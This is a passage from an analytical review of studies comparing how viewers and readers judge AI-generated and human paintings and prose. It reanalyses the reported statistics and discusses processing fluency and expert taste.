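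The objection doesn't apply to human artists who work digitally. The highest-rated human picture, *Five Minutes of Silence*, was a digital work showing lights in the sky. Alexander found it on DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work. Its rating fits the idea that the screen put the painters at a disadvantage, though it is only one picture.

How serious the problem is depends on what the test is for. Many people see paintings mostly on screens, and Alexander's vote is some evidence of what a group of blog readers liked there. It is weaker evidence of what they would like in a museum. Read describes the test more narrowly, as a measure of how well AI can imitate a compressed reproduction of a painting in a way that pleases a subscriber to Astral Codex Ten.

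Lantz adds in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence* that the pictures had also lost their context, the situation in which an artist made a work and the other works it responds to. Like the loss of scale, this probably hurts old paintings more than new AI pictures. One of the human works was a painting from around 1435 of Saint Anthony tempted by a heap of gold. Someone scraped the gold out of the bottom corner long ago, and Alexander's form called the picture "Saint In Mountains", so neither the image nor the title showed viewers the temptation.

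## Controlled studies of AI and human paintings

Researchers can control things in laboratory studies of pictures that Scott Alexander couldn't in his online test, such as whether viewers know that AI is involved, but their results still conflict. Viewers in one study preferred AI pictures to lesser-known works by famous painters, and those in another clearly preferred them to human works found through Google. In a third study, viewers liked the human works more, although they could hardly tell them from the AI pictures.

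### Fifty matched pairs

Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues at Western Sydney University paired fifty human paintings with fifty AI pictures in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). The paintings were by famous artists in styles from baroque to Post-Impressionism, but the researchers left out any that the website WikiArt lists as famous works. They also wanted pictures typical of each painter, so they excluded works such as Van Gogh's charcoal drawings.

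The researchers made the AI pictures with OpenAI's DALL·E 2, using prompts such as "Paul Cezanne style still life painting". DALL·E 2 produces several pictures for each prompt, and the researchers selected ones that resembled the painter's real work in colour, style and composition, rather than the most appealing ones.

The viewers were students, averaging about 22 years old, who took part online for course credit. One group of 127 saw the two pictures in each pair side by side and clicked the one they liked more. Nobody told them that AI had made any of the pictures, and the researchers mixed in fifty random pairings to hide the purpose of the study. A separate group of 137 saw the same pairs, knew that AI had made one picture in each, and tried to identify it.

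The first group chose the AI picture more than half the time (d = 0.48), and the second group identified it more than half the time (d = 0.31). The d value is the distance between the average score and 50%, in standard deviations of the students' individual scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of the first group preferred the AI picture in most pairs, and about 62% of the second group identified it in most pairs.

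The article's text doesn't give the average percentages, but we can estimate them. Even if students had chosen at random, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, because each made only fifty choices. With that spread, a d of 0.48 means that students chose AI about 53% of the time, and with a spread of 15 points, about 57%. The preference was therefore probably modest, as it was in Alexander's test, where AI made 52% of the pictures and received 55.6% of the votes for favourite, according to a full count by Chen and colleagues.

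As in the Czech poetry study, the statistical tests account for differences between people but not between works, so another fifty pairs might give a somewhat different result.

### Liked more and recognised more often

Mistaking AI work for human work can't explain why students preferred the DALL·E 2 pictures, though it may have helped the AI poems in Porter and Machery's study, where readers often made that mistake. The students who chose between the pictures and the paintings had no reason to think about AI. Students who were looking for AI could identify it better than chance, so if some of the first group did suspect AI, they would have suspected the right pictures more often than not, which would have lowered AI's score. So the students must have liked something visible in the AI pictures that the paintings had less of.

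Across individual pairs, the AI pictures that the first group liked most tended to be the ones that the second group found easiest to detect. The correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It stayed the same when van Hees and colleagues allowed for differences in brightness, contrast and entropy, a measure of how varied an image is. They think the same features made the pictures both appealing and recognisable as AI, but they don't know which.

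Another possibility is that the second group used attractiveness as a clue, in the opposite way to Porter and Machery's readers. Students who couldn't tell which picture was AI-generated may have clicked the more polished one. A group that always clicked the more attractive picture would pick the AI one as often as the first group preferred it, which was more than half the time, even if it noticed no other sign of AI. Asking some students to do both tasks would help to test this.

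In Alexander's data, Chen and colleagues found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their own favourite. This finding and the correlation can both be true, because Chen and colleagues compared different people's judgments of the same picture, while the Sydney researchers compared different pictures. For example, most viewers might like an AI landscape with glowing colours and also suspect that AI made it, even if the people who love it most are the least likely to suspect this.

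### A study in which viewers preferred human art

Samo and Highhouse (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Art*, also showed people pictures without mentioning AI, but their viewers preferred the human works. According to the press office of Bowling Green State University, where both researchers worked, viewers rated the pictures on 30 to 50 aesthetic criteria (BGSU, 2023). When asked who had made the pictures, viewers were right only 50–60% of the time and typically said they were 50% confident.

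Viewers' responses to the human and AI pictures differed most in self-reflection, attraction, nostalgia and amusement. They reported more of all four when looking at the human works, but they couldn't explain why.

Samo suggests the uncanny valley as an explanation, meaning the unease people can feel about something almost but not quite human. Viewers may have noticed small faults in the AI pictures without being aware of them. This would explain how people can prefer human art without recognising it, but the four judgments don't test the idea directly. Nostalgia, for instance, could come from a picture's subject. BGSU's *Machine learning* (2023) illustrates the study with Cézanne's *Banks of the Seine at Médan* beside an AI landscape of Paris. The two are similar in style but show different places, and a viewer may feel more warmly about one of those places.

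If small faults explain the preference for human art, that preference should shrink as image generators improve. Samo told the university that the generators had already improved since he collected the data, and that he wasn't sure people could still tell the difference.

### Midjourney pictures against little-known human works

*Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias toward AI-generated artworks* (Grassini and Koivisto, 2024) reports the largest preference for AI pictures. The researchers asked 201 adults in the United Kingdom to rate forty pictures, half made by humans and half made with version 4 of the image generator Midjourney. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI pictures averaged 59.2 for liking and the human ones 47.3. Viewers also reported more positive emotion when looking at the AI pictures.

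The difference in liking has a d of 1.48, which isn't comparable with the 0.671 for Porter and Machery's poems because Grassini and Koivisto divided the average gap by the standard deviation of the gap across viewers, about 8 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 93% of viewers gave the AI pictures a higher average rating than the human ones. The large d therefore means that nearly everyone preferred this set of AI pictures, but not necessarily by a wide margin.

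These viewers could not tell the AI pictures from the human ones. On a scale from 0 (most likely human) to 100 (most likely AI), they gave the AI pictures an average of 41.7 and the human ones 43.3, so they rated the human pictures as slightly more likely to be AI-made. As with the poems, they liked a picture less the more strongly they believed AI had made it.

Grassini and Koivisto warn that the comparison was unfair. They repeated their Midjourney prompts until they got pictures of acceptable quality, but picked the human works from Google Images without considering how good they looked. This extra quality control for the AI pictures took away the human works' usual advantage. Science Norway reports that the human works were not well known.

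Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, asked 46 Polish master's students in cognitive or computer science to rate two human and two AI-generated pictures. One of the human pictures was a seventeenth-century interior by Willem van Haecht, which she matched with an AI picture of similar complexity and colour. The students rated the AI and human works about equally, but four pictures are too few to support a general conclusion.

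Gajewska took the study's DALL·E 2 pictures from OpenAI's social media posts, where the company is likely to have shown its best results. She then looked for human works that resembled them. In the Sydney study, by contrast, the AI pictures had to resemble the human painters' work.

### Does the question format matter?

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, suspected that results differ between studies partly because preferences are measured in different ways. In one experiment, 102 people chose between two pictures and tended to prefer the human art. Another experiment, in which 250 people rated pictures on a scale, gave a conflicting result. The researchers conclude that ratings of single pictures may not be sensitive enough to detect a preference that appears in direct comparisons. Their abstract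 doesn't state whether viewers knew which pictures were AI-generated, so this may not be a blind preference.

The format can't explain the whole disagreement. The Sydney students also chose between two pictures, and they preferred AI. Samo and Highhouse used ratings, as did Grassini and Koivisto, but the two studies found opposite preferences. Which pictures a study used probably matters more than the format.

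Chen and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Chamberlain and others in which 65 people rated 60 images and sorted them into human-made and computer-generated. Some people rated the images first, and others sorted them first. People gave lower ratings to images they thought were computer-generated, and the order of the tasks made no difference.

### Other reasons the results might differ

The table compares the two studies that found a preference for AI pictures. For each feature, it also shows whether any picture study described here deliberately varied it.

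| Feature | Van Hees and colleagues | Grassini and Koivisto | Varied on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fame of the human works | Lesser-known works by famous painters | Little-known works | No |
| Style | Baroque to Post-Impressionism | Impressionism, Expressionism, Cubism, abstract and traditional Japanese art | Yes, by Grassini and Koivisto |
| Selection of AI pictures | By hand, for likeness to a painter | New attempts until the quality was acceptable | No |
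| Image generator | DALL·E 2 | Midjourney v4 | No |
| Reproduction on screen | Square crops, 200 × 200 pixels | Square crops, with visual noise added to even out image quality | No |

Van Hees and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the painters' best-known works may have helped AI, because some of those works may be famous for qualities that any viewer would enjoy. Viewers might recognise such works, so the researchers suggest showing them to people who have never seen them before, though such people would be hard to find.

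Grassini and Koivisto found that viewers preferred the AI pictures in all five styles. If they divided the pictures evenly, each style had only four human and four AI works, so the comparison within each style is rough. Style can also affect whether people think a picture was made by a person or an AI. *Eyes can tell* describes earlier research in which people called representational pictures human more often than chance, but abstract ones about half the time.

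Selecting the best AI poems had only a small effect on preference in Köbis and Mossink's test, but selection could matter more for pictures, because a viewer can spot a misshapen hand at a glance. A study could measure this by showing some viewers the first picture generated from each prompt and others the best of several.

Older image generators may have made worse pictures. Gajewska describes a 2019 study by Hong and Curran in which viewers rated human works higher for composition, expression and aesthetic value, whether the label credited a human or an AI. But the generators' age is a doubtful explanation for the disagreement between the two main studies here. *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the Sydney study, reported the same preference as the 2025 article, and it appeared in the same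 year as Samo and Highhouse's study. The 2025 article is therefore evidence about image generators from 2023 or earlier.

At 200 × 200 pixels, a painting loses its brushwork and texture, but an AI picture also loses many of its small faults. If Samo is right that such faults put people off, tiny images could remove much of the human advantage. The Sydney students also judged 100 pairs in about five minutes, or three seconds per pair. The digital artist Ilzo says AI pictures disappoint on a closer look, and the students hardly had time for one. Researchers could test both ideas by showing the same pairs at two sizes and for two lengths of time.

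### Viewers with art training

Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, compared people with different amounts of art education, but only on their guesses about which paintings were AI-generated. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make close imitations of six paintings, including Frans Hals's *The Merry Drinker* and Grant Wood's *American Gothic*. From 120 attempts, they chose six images that had no obvious faults and kept the original's subject and composition. Participants saw each painting beside its imitation and picked the one they thought was AI-generated.

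| Art education | Participants | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 46.6% | 42.3% to 50.9% |
| Some | 221 | 58.4% | 55.4% to 61.5% |
| Professional | 57 | 52.6% | 46.2% to 59.0% |
| All | 356 | 54.9% | 52.5% to 57.3% |

Only the people with some art education did reliably better than chance. The professional group was small, and its score did not differ significantly from either of the other two groups' scores, so the result doesn't show that professional training makes people worse at the task.

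Accuracy also varied widely between paintings. Participants were right 86.2% of the time about the Hals but only 32.6% about *American Gothic*, where about two thirds mistook Wood's original for the AI picture. Huang and colleagues suggest that Hals's loose brushwork stood out against the smoother imitation, while Wood's smooth surfaces, stiff figures and geometric composition already look artificial to many people. Without the Hals pair, overall accuracy would have been 48.7%, so the above-chance result depends on that one painting.

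Knowledge of AI art may help people tell AI pictures from human ones more than knowledge of human art does. *ArtBrain* (2024) tested people on 25 human and 25 AI pictures, and they were right 53.8% of the time. Accuracy rose with knowledge of AI art but stayed low among people who knew a lot about human art and little about AI art. The professional artists who did better than average in Alexander's test may therefore have done so partly because they had seen many AI pictures.

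None of this shows whether trained viewers like different pictures. Van Hees and colleagues asked students how artistic they were and how much they knew and cared about art, and found almost no correlation between their answers and their preference for AI pictures (r = 0.02). But the students rated themselves, and their average rating for knowledge of art history was only about 31 out of 100, so the group probably included few experts.

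## Trained writers and general readers judge the same pages

Few tests of AI poems and pictures show whether experts and general audiences prefer different works. Both Alexander's test and Porter and Machery's compared more and less experienced people only on their ability to spot AI work.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, published by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon in October 2025 and later revised, is the most careful comparison of the two groups' judgments. It uses literary prose. When AI models worked only from a prompt, readers with graduate training in writing clearly preferred passages by human writers, while general readers mildly preferred the AI passages. When the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, both groups chose the AI passages more often than not. The published statistics overstate how certain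 this result is for the trained readers.

### Why prose is useful evidence about poetry

The passages were at most 450 words long, which left little room for plot. Like poems, they had to succeed mainly through voice, imagery and word choice. Language models' poems and prose are also similar in their wording. The poems often repeat words such as "whisper" and "echo", and the trained readers complained about ready-made phrases in the prose.

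But prose has no regular rhyme or metre, which may be much of what general readers like in chatbot verse. The human passages were also in modern English and told the same events as the AI ones, so they were probably easier to understand than Chaucer or Eliot. The study can therefore show whether expert and general judgments differ even without rhyme or obscurity, but not how much either matters in poetry.

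Almost none of the 28 trained readers specialised in poetry either. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, lists 27 who had completed or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, and one doctoral student in English. Only one of the MFA students specialised in poetry.

### How the writers and models produced the passages

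With help from five doctoral students in English literature, the researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf, Gabriel García Márquez and Han Kang. For each author, three of the 28 trained writers received twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another of the author's passages. Each writer then wrote their own version of the summarized passage in the author's style. The work paid $75 per passage and had no time limit.

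Three models from 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with an AI passage based on the same summary.

For a second comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, training a separate version further on the work of each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. Then they trained the model to produce the original passage from its summary, leaving out the passage they would use in the test. Each fine-tuned model wrote one new passage, which readers compared with each of the three human versions, making 90 pairs.

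Three trained readers judged each pair, along with 19 general readers in the first comparison and 21 in the second. The 516 general readers, recruited through Prolific, were college-educated and came from the United States and the United Kingdom. Nobody told either group who or what had written a passage. For each pair, some readers chose the better-written passage, while others also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style.

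Readers compared the AI passages with talented young writers' imitations of famous authors such as Woolf. The study didn't use the originals because readers might have recognised them or found them online. Porter and Machery's readers, by contrast, compared ChatGPT's poems with real work by famous poets.

The question about quality also went beyond personal liking by asking readers to consider how well the ideas flowed together, how natural and smooth the writing was, and how well it achieved its goals. This may have helped the AI passages, since chatbots write smoothly. But both groups saw the same question, so its wording alone can't explain why they answered differently.

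### Turning the odds ratios into win rates

For writing quality, trained readers chose the prompted models' passage over the human one in about 27% of pairs. The paper reports its main results as odds ratios, and the ratio for this comparison, 0.13, is easy to misread as meaning that readers chose the AI passage 0.13 times as often as the human one, or in about 12% of pairs.

The difference arises because the statistical model counts each choice twice, once for the AI passage and once for the human passage. Let *p* be the share of pairs that AI wins. The odds that readers choose the AI passage are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the odds that they choose the human passage are (1 − *p*) / *p*. The odds ratio (OR) divides the first by the second:

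OR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)]²

To get back to the win rate, we therefore have to take the square root first:

*p* = √OR / (1 + √OR)

For the trained readers and the fine-tuned models, the odds ratio was 1.87. Its square root is about 1.37, and 1.37 / 2.37 is 58%, which matches the probability in the paper. The same calculation converts the general readers' 5.42 to 70%, which also matches. For prompted models, the formula is accurate only to within a percentage point, because the researchers averaged the results of three models on a logarithmic scale.

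| Writing quality | Odds ratio | Win rate if misread | Actual AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, prompted models | 0.13 | 12% | 27% |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.82 | 65% | 57% |
| Trained readers, fine-tuned models | 1.87 | 65% | 58% |
| General readers, fine-tuned models | 5.42 | 84% | 70% |

The paper describes the trained readers as having "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing over the prompted models. On quality, they chose the human passage 73% of the time, about 2.7 times as often as the AI one. That is still a strong preference, and the general readers disagreed with them about which side wrote better. But the general readers preferred the AI passages only mildly, at 57%, about the same share that chose amateur poets over GPT-2 in Köbis and Mossink's first experiment.

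The averages also hide large differences between models. This table gives the share of pairs each model won on writing quality.

| Model | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |

Of the three prompted models, GPT-4o did best with general readers and tied for last with trained ones. Claude nearly matched the human writers even with trained readers, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 54% for its win rate. The trained readers' dislike of AI prose was therefore mostly directed at GPT-4o and Gemini. Since all three companies have replaced these models, the 27% is a poor guide to how experts would judge AI prose now.

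After fine-tuning, the gap between the two groups shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's earlier analysis, with 131 general readers, had not found a clear gap after fine-tuning. The revised study used 516, although the original plan was for 120. Adding people after seeing early results makes it easier to mistake a chance difference for a real one. For writing quality, however, the difference between the groups has a p-value of about 0.00006, which is too small for this to be a serious worry. The difference for style is more doubtful, with a p-value of 0.021.

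### How much the readers agreed with one another

The researchers measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa (κ), which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is how often two readers of the same pair made the same choice, and *P*ₑ is how often they would do so by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers on the quality of the prompted models' passages.

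If the researchers calculated kappa from whether readers chose the human or the AI passage, these kappa values mean that two trained readers would agree about 77% of the time, compared with 60% by chance. Two general readers would agree about 55% of the time, compared with 51% by chance.

General readers chose AI in 57% of 2,850 judgments, which is too many to be luck, so as a group they did prefer it. Their low kappa means that they disagreed about which AI passages were better than the human passages paired with them. Kappa can be low even when a group has a clear preference. If every general reader had a 57% chance of choosing AI in every pair, whatever the passages were like, the group would still prefer AI, but kappa would be zero because knowing one reader's choice wouldn't help to predict another's.

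They may have disagreed because their tastes differ, or because some of them chose carelessly. The researchers' 30-second minimum per comparison was a lenient check, since finishing two 450-word passages in that time would require reading 1,800 words a minute.

Random clicking can't create a preference for AI and would only hide part of one. If a third of the general readers' choices had been random, AI would have won about 61% of the rest. Hurried reading is a bigger problem, because people who skim may favour smooth text, as The Luddite argued about the poetry ratings. The trained readers earned $75 for every ten quality comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so some of the difference between the groups could reflect effort rather than training. Researchers could test this by paying some general readers as much as the experts, and by showing people a few of the same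 pairs twice to see whether their choices change.

Averaging many readers also brings out a shared taste that is hard to see in any two of them. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, estimates how reliable the average of *k* judges is when a single judge's reliability is *r*:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If we use kappa as a rough value for *r*, reliability is 0.62 for the average of 19 general readers and 0.68 for the average of three trained readers. Two panels of 19 general readers would therefore agree with each other almost as closely as two panels of three trained readers would.

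The trained readers' higher agreement doesn't prove they were right. They were all between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had mostly studied in similar programmes, so they may have learned the same likes and dislikes.

Agreement among judges also affects how large a preference looks. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, but they counted the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, so a two-to-one vote for the human passage became a full human win. Counted individually, the same experts' votes favored the human passages 73% of the time, which is a better guide to what a single trained reader would choose.

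### Clichés and the trained readers' change of mind

In one of the paper's examples, a passage modelled on the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, a man emails everyone he knows to say that he is gay. He expects outrage and gets mild approval. The prompted GPT-4o version compared his draft subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks afterwards to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and ended by explaining that he was on a hero's journey with no villain. All three trained readers chose the human version. They disliked the strained comparisons, and some complained that the ending explained what the passage had already made clear.

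The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote a ruder, more rambling version full of internet slang. All three trained readers preferred it to the same human passage and praised its distinctive voice. One found the human passage "very distant and expository", although a reader in the earlier comparison had called it vulnerable and direct. Readers judged the passages in pairs, so their opinion of the human passage could depend on which AI version they read with it.

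The researchers measured cliché density, the percentage of a passage's words that belong to clichés. A newer Claude model listed possible clichés, and two of the researchers checked the list separately and kept only the phrases they both accepted. They also ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates the likelihood that AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages as AI-written, compared with 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages and none of the human ones. Passages with more clichés tended to get higher Pangram scores (*r* = 0.60).

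With prompted models, trained readers were less likely to choose passages with high Pangram scores. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of this link before fine-tuning and 1.3% after, which is indistinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon conclude that fine-tuning won over the trained readers by removing clichés and other habits typical of AI.

This explanation is plausible and fits the readers' comments, but the statistics support it only weakly. Pangram gave nearly all human passages a score near 0 and nearly all prompted AI passages a score near 1, so the score mostly showed who wrote the passage. The finding that trained readers preferred low-scoring passages is therefore mostly the same as the finding that they preferred human ones. After fine-tuning, nearly every passage scored close to 0, which left little difference in scores for clichés to explain. Even before fine-tuning,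 clichés accounted for less than a fifth of the link between scores and preferences. A better test would remove the clichés from the prompted passages, change nothing else, and ask trained readers to judge them again.

The general readers favoured the prompted passages that Pangram easily recognised, so clichés did not put them off in the same way. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's summary says these readers' written reasons were mostly about flow, organisation and clarity. Trained readers wrote more about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

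The fine-tuned models had other advantages. They learned from an author's complete works, on average 583 times as much text as the prompt contained, while the human writers had twenty samples and whatever they had already read. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct the grammar and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages. In rare cases, they replaced a passage that left out part of the summary or copied the author's text. They don't mention correcting the human passages.

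The AI passages still contained some copying. About 10% of the words in the Kazuo Ishiguro imitation were in phrases that also appear in his books, the highest share for any author. But copying probably doesn't explain the AI passages' success, because the Ishiguro imitation won only 49% of its quality comparisons, tied for the lowest rate among the 30 authors.

#### Did the trained readers really come to prefer AI?

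The fine-tuned models' 58% win rate with trained readers has a published 95% confidence interval of 52% to 64%. Like the statistics in several of the poetry and picture studies, this interval accounts for differences between readers but not between passages. This matters here because the trained readers agreed strongly about the fine-tuned passages (κ = 0.67). When three people nearly always give the same verdict on a pair, they provide little more evidence about AI writing in general than one person does.

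A rough correction divides the 270 judgments by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.67, or 2.34, leaving the equivalent of about 115 independent judgments. The interval then runs from about 49% to 67%, which includes an even split. It should probably be wider, since each of the 30 AI passages appeared in three pairs. It is therefore safe to conclude that trained readers no longer preferred the human passages on quality, but not that they had come to prefer the AI ones.

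The other main results also hold after the same correction. General readers chose the fine-tuned passages 70% of the time, with a corrected range of about 66% to 74%, and the prompted ones 57% of the time, with a range of 55% to 60%. Trained readers chose the prompted models' passages 27% of the time, which is still far below half after the correction. When judging closeness to the original author's style, they chose the fine-tuned passages 74% of the time, which remains well above half.

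### Judges who had written the human passages

The 28 trained readers had also written all the human passages. None of them judged their own, but they might have favoured work by people with similar training. Readers who had already tried to imitate the same author might also have preferred passages that resembled their own.

These biases would have helped the human side in both comparisons, so they can't explain why the fine-tuned models did so well. They could explain part of the human side's large win over the prompted models, whose passages had obvious signs of AI. Trained readers who noticed those signs may have marked the passages down for them. The study didn't ask readers to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each passage, so we can't tell how often this happened. Editors or critics who had written none of the passages would have been better judges for this purpose.

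When the trained readers preferred AI-generated passages, they don't seem to have known that AI had written them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the readers a few weeks later and told them which of their preferred passages were AI-generated. Some were shocked, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

### Expert judges of poetry

An older test showed poems to both experts and ordinary readers, but it asked only about the poems' origin. In *Chinese Poetry Generation with Planning based Neural Network*, Wang, He and colleagues (2016) built a program that wrote classical Chinese quatrains, four-line poems with strict rules about rhyme and tone. The program chose a keyword for each line, then wrote the line from that keyword and the lines before it.

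The researchers randomly picked twenty quatrains by ancient poets and had the program write new ones with the same titles. They showed each human poem beside its machine counterpart to 40 people with university degrees, four of whom were professionals in Chinese literature. The judges could pick the poem they thought was human or say they couldn't tell.

| Judges | Chose the human poem | Chose the machine poem | Couldn't tell |
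|---|---|---|---|
| 36 ordinary judges | 50.1% | 38.6% | 11.3% |
| 4 experts | 83.7% | 6.3% | 10.0% |

Wang and colleagues add the last two columns together and report that 49.9% of the machine poems passed with ordinary judges and 16.3% with experts. The 49.9% includes cases in which judges gave no answer, so it doesn't mean that ordinary judges were guessing. When judges did choose a poem, ordinary judges were right 56% of the time and experts 93% of the time.

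There were only four experts, but their success wasn't luck. The percentages are consistent with each judge seeing twenty pairs, so the experts made about 80 judgments and chose the machine poem only five times. Some may have recognised the ancient poems. They may also have noticed broken rules of rhyme or tone that ordinary readers missed. When five experts rated other poems by the same program, they scored them lower on following those rules than on fluency, coherence or meaning.

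The program was a small neural network, far weaker than a modern language model, so the result is weak evidence about whether experts could still spot machine poems. Newer panels judged poems from models closer to current ones, but those studies don't compare the two groups' preferences. The readers in *Creating a digital poet* judged only whether a human or an AI wrote each poem, as did the panel used by Biswas and colleagues. Biswas and colleagues stress that 30 of the AI poems were never identified as AI, but at most two people judged each poem, so chance would produce at least that many.

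The seven experts who rated poems for Li, Wang and Wilkinson judged quality, but no general readers rated the same poems, so we can't tell whether the two groups would have disagreed. To find out, researchers could repeat the prose experiment with poetry, asking poets and general readers to judge the same pairs of poems, some rhymed and some in free verse.

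## Why general and expert taste part, and whether experts judge better

Research on ease and familiarity offers a plausible explanation for why trained and general readers judged the same prose so differently, but researchers have checked only part of that explanation in blind tests. It is harder to settle whether experts judge better, because few blind tests have measured which works experts prefer.

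### Ease and first impressions

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, propose that the more easily people take something in, the more they like it. It can be easy to perceive, like a sharp photograph, or easy to understand, like a clear sentence. Either kind of ease feels slightly pleasant, and people assume the pleasure comes from the work itself. Porter and Machery's explanation of why readers liked ChatGPT's poems is based on this idea.

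In one experiment that Reber and colleagues describe, people saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, such as a desk or a bird. Just before each picture, the researchers flashed an outline too briefly for anyone to notice. When the outline matched the object, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. In another experiment, images that were easier to process produced more activity in the muscle used for smiling. This happened within three seconds, before people rated the images.

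People understand rhyming statements more easily and are more likely to believe a claim when it rhymes. ChatGPT's regular rhymes could therefore make its poems easier to understand and make them seem wiser as well as more pleasant.

Reber and colleagues also argue that people enjoy ease most when they expected difficulty. Someone who remembers struggling with poetry at school might be especially pleased by a poem that makes sense at once. Most of Porter and Machery's readers seldom read poetry, so this effect could have favored ChatGPT's poems, but Porter and Machery did not ask them what they had expected.

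Most of this research used simple things such as shapes, faces and short melodies, which produce mild reactions. A poem can also move, bore or offend a reader, and those reactions may matter far more than ease.

### Typical poems and typical pictures

People also tend to like typical examples of a category. Researchers have found this with colour patches, furniture and paintings. In one study, listeners gave high ratings to an average of several musicians' performances.

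The average had lost each player's quirks, and listeners did not seem to miss them.

Reber and colleagues attribute this to people processing typical things more easily and faster. In one experiment, people studied dot patterns that were all variations on an original they had not been shown. When they later saw the original, they preferred it to other new patterns and wrongly thought they had seen it before.

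ChatGPT's rhymed four-line stanzas may have a similar appeal for general readers, even if those readers know no poem quite like them. Experts have read more widely, including a lot of unrhymed recent verse, so they probably have a different idea of what is typical. Similarly, in a music study that Reber and colleagues cite, novices preferred typical chord progressions and experts did not.

Experts may also be tired of these poems because they have read many like them. The stock openings that Matthews and Hamilton counted look stale only to someone who has seen them many times. This could be why Porter and Machery's readers, who each saw five ChatGPT poems in the rating experiment, did not rate them less original than the human ones.

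### One quick reading or many

If people like things partly because they are easy to see, the effect should depend on how long they look. In an experiment that showed circles for between 0.3 and 10 seconds, people found the circles prettier when they stood out strongly from the background, but only at the shorter times. After ten seconds, even the faint circles were easy to see.

Poems may work in a similar way, although a circle is much simpler than a poem by Eliot. The clarity of ChatGPT's poems should help them most when people read them once and quickly. Rereading should help a difficult poem more than an easy one, because the easy one is already mostly clear.

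Repetition can also bore people. In one study, liking rose over the first nine exposures but had fallen by the 27th if the repetition was obvious. Repetition raises liking more reliably for complex pictures than for simple ones, which again suggests that difficult work gains more from repeated exposure.

Reber and colleagues give two reasons why experts might like complex work more than novices do. First, training makes complex work easier to take in, so a poet may enjoy Eliot for the same reason a novice enjoys a ChatGPT poem. Second, experts think more about the ideas behind a work and about what counts as good taste, so they may enjoy an easy poem and still give it a low rating. Measuring activity in the muscle used for smiling could help separate these explanations. If experts smiled at an AI picture and then rated it low, the second explanation would look more likely.

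| Prediction | What the blind tests found |
|---|---|
| General audiences prefer easier work on a quick look | Fits the poetry ratings, but nobody measured ease directly |
| They prefer work close to their idea of a typical poem or picture | Fits the success of rhymed verse and Impressionist-style pictures, but nobody measured typicality |
| The preference shrinks when people have more time | Not tested |
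| The preference shrinks or reverses with rereading | Not tested |
| Experts find difficult work easier than general audiences do | Not tested |

The first prediction has the most support, mainly from readers who complained that the human poems made no sense. But ChatGPT's poems also differed from the human ones in rhyme, mood and vocabulary. To separate the effect of ease from these differences, researchers could measure how long people take to read each poem, test their understanding, or add explanatory notes to the difficult poems and see whether the ratings rise.

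Ease of processing can't fully explain taste either. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, cite research in which people like things that are difficult to process. As their title suggests, a work can be interesting without being immediately pleasant. None of Porter and Machery's fourteen scales measured how interesting a poem was, so a difficult poem could have intrigued readers but gained little in its ratings.

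### Hume's critics and Bourdieu's classes

The philosopher David Hume accepted that taste is a matter of feeling but thought some people judge better than others. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), he describes good critics as sensible people with fine perception who have practised, compared many works and freed themselves from prejudice. When such critics agree, he argues, their verdict is the standard of taste.

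Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and both praise it, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap.

The key proves the tasters right. Art experts can sometimes offer similar proof, as when Ilzo pointed out that the disks on the *Ancient Gate* didn't match. But it's harder to find such proof that Whitman is better than ChatGPT. Davis thinks one could define measurable criteria, such as richness and sophistication, on which Whitman's poem would easily score higher. He doesn't develop such a measure, and a reader who wants cheering up could reasonably ask why those criteria should determine which poem is better.

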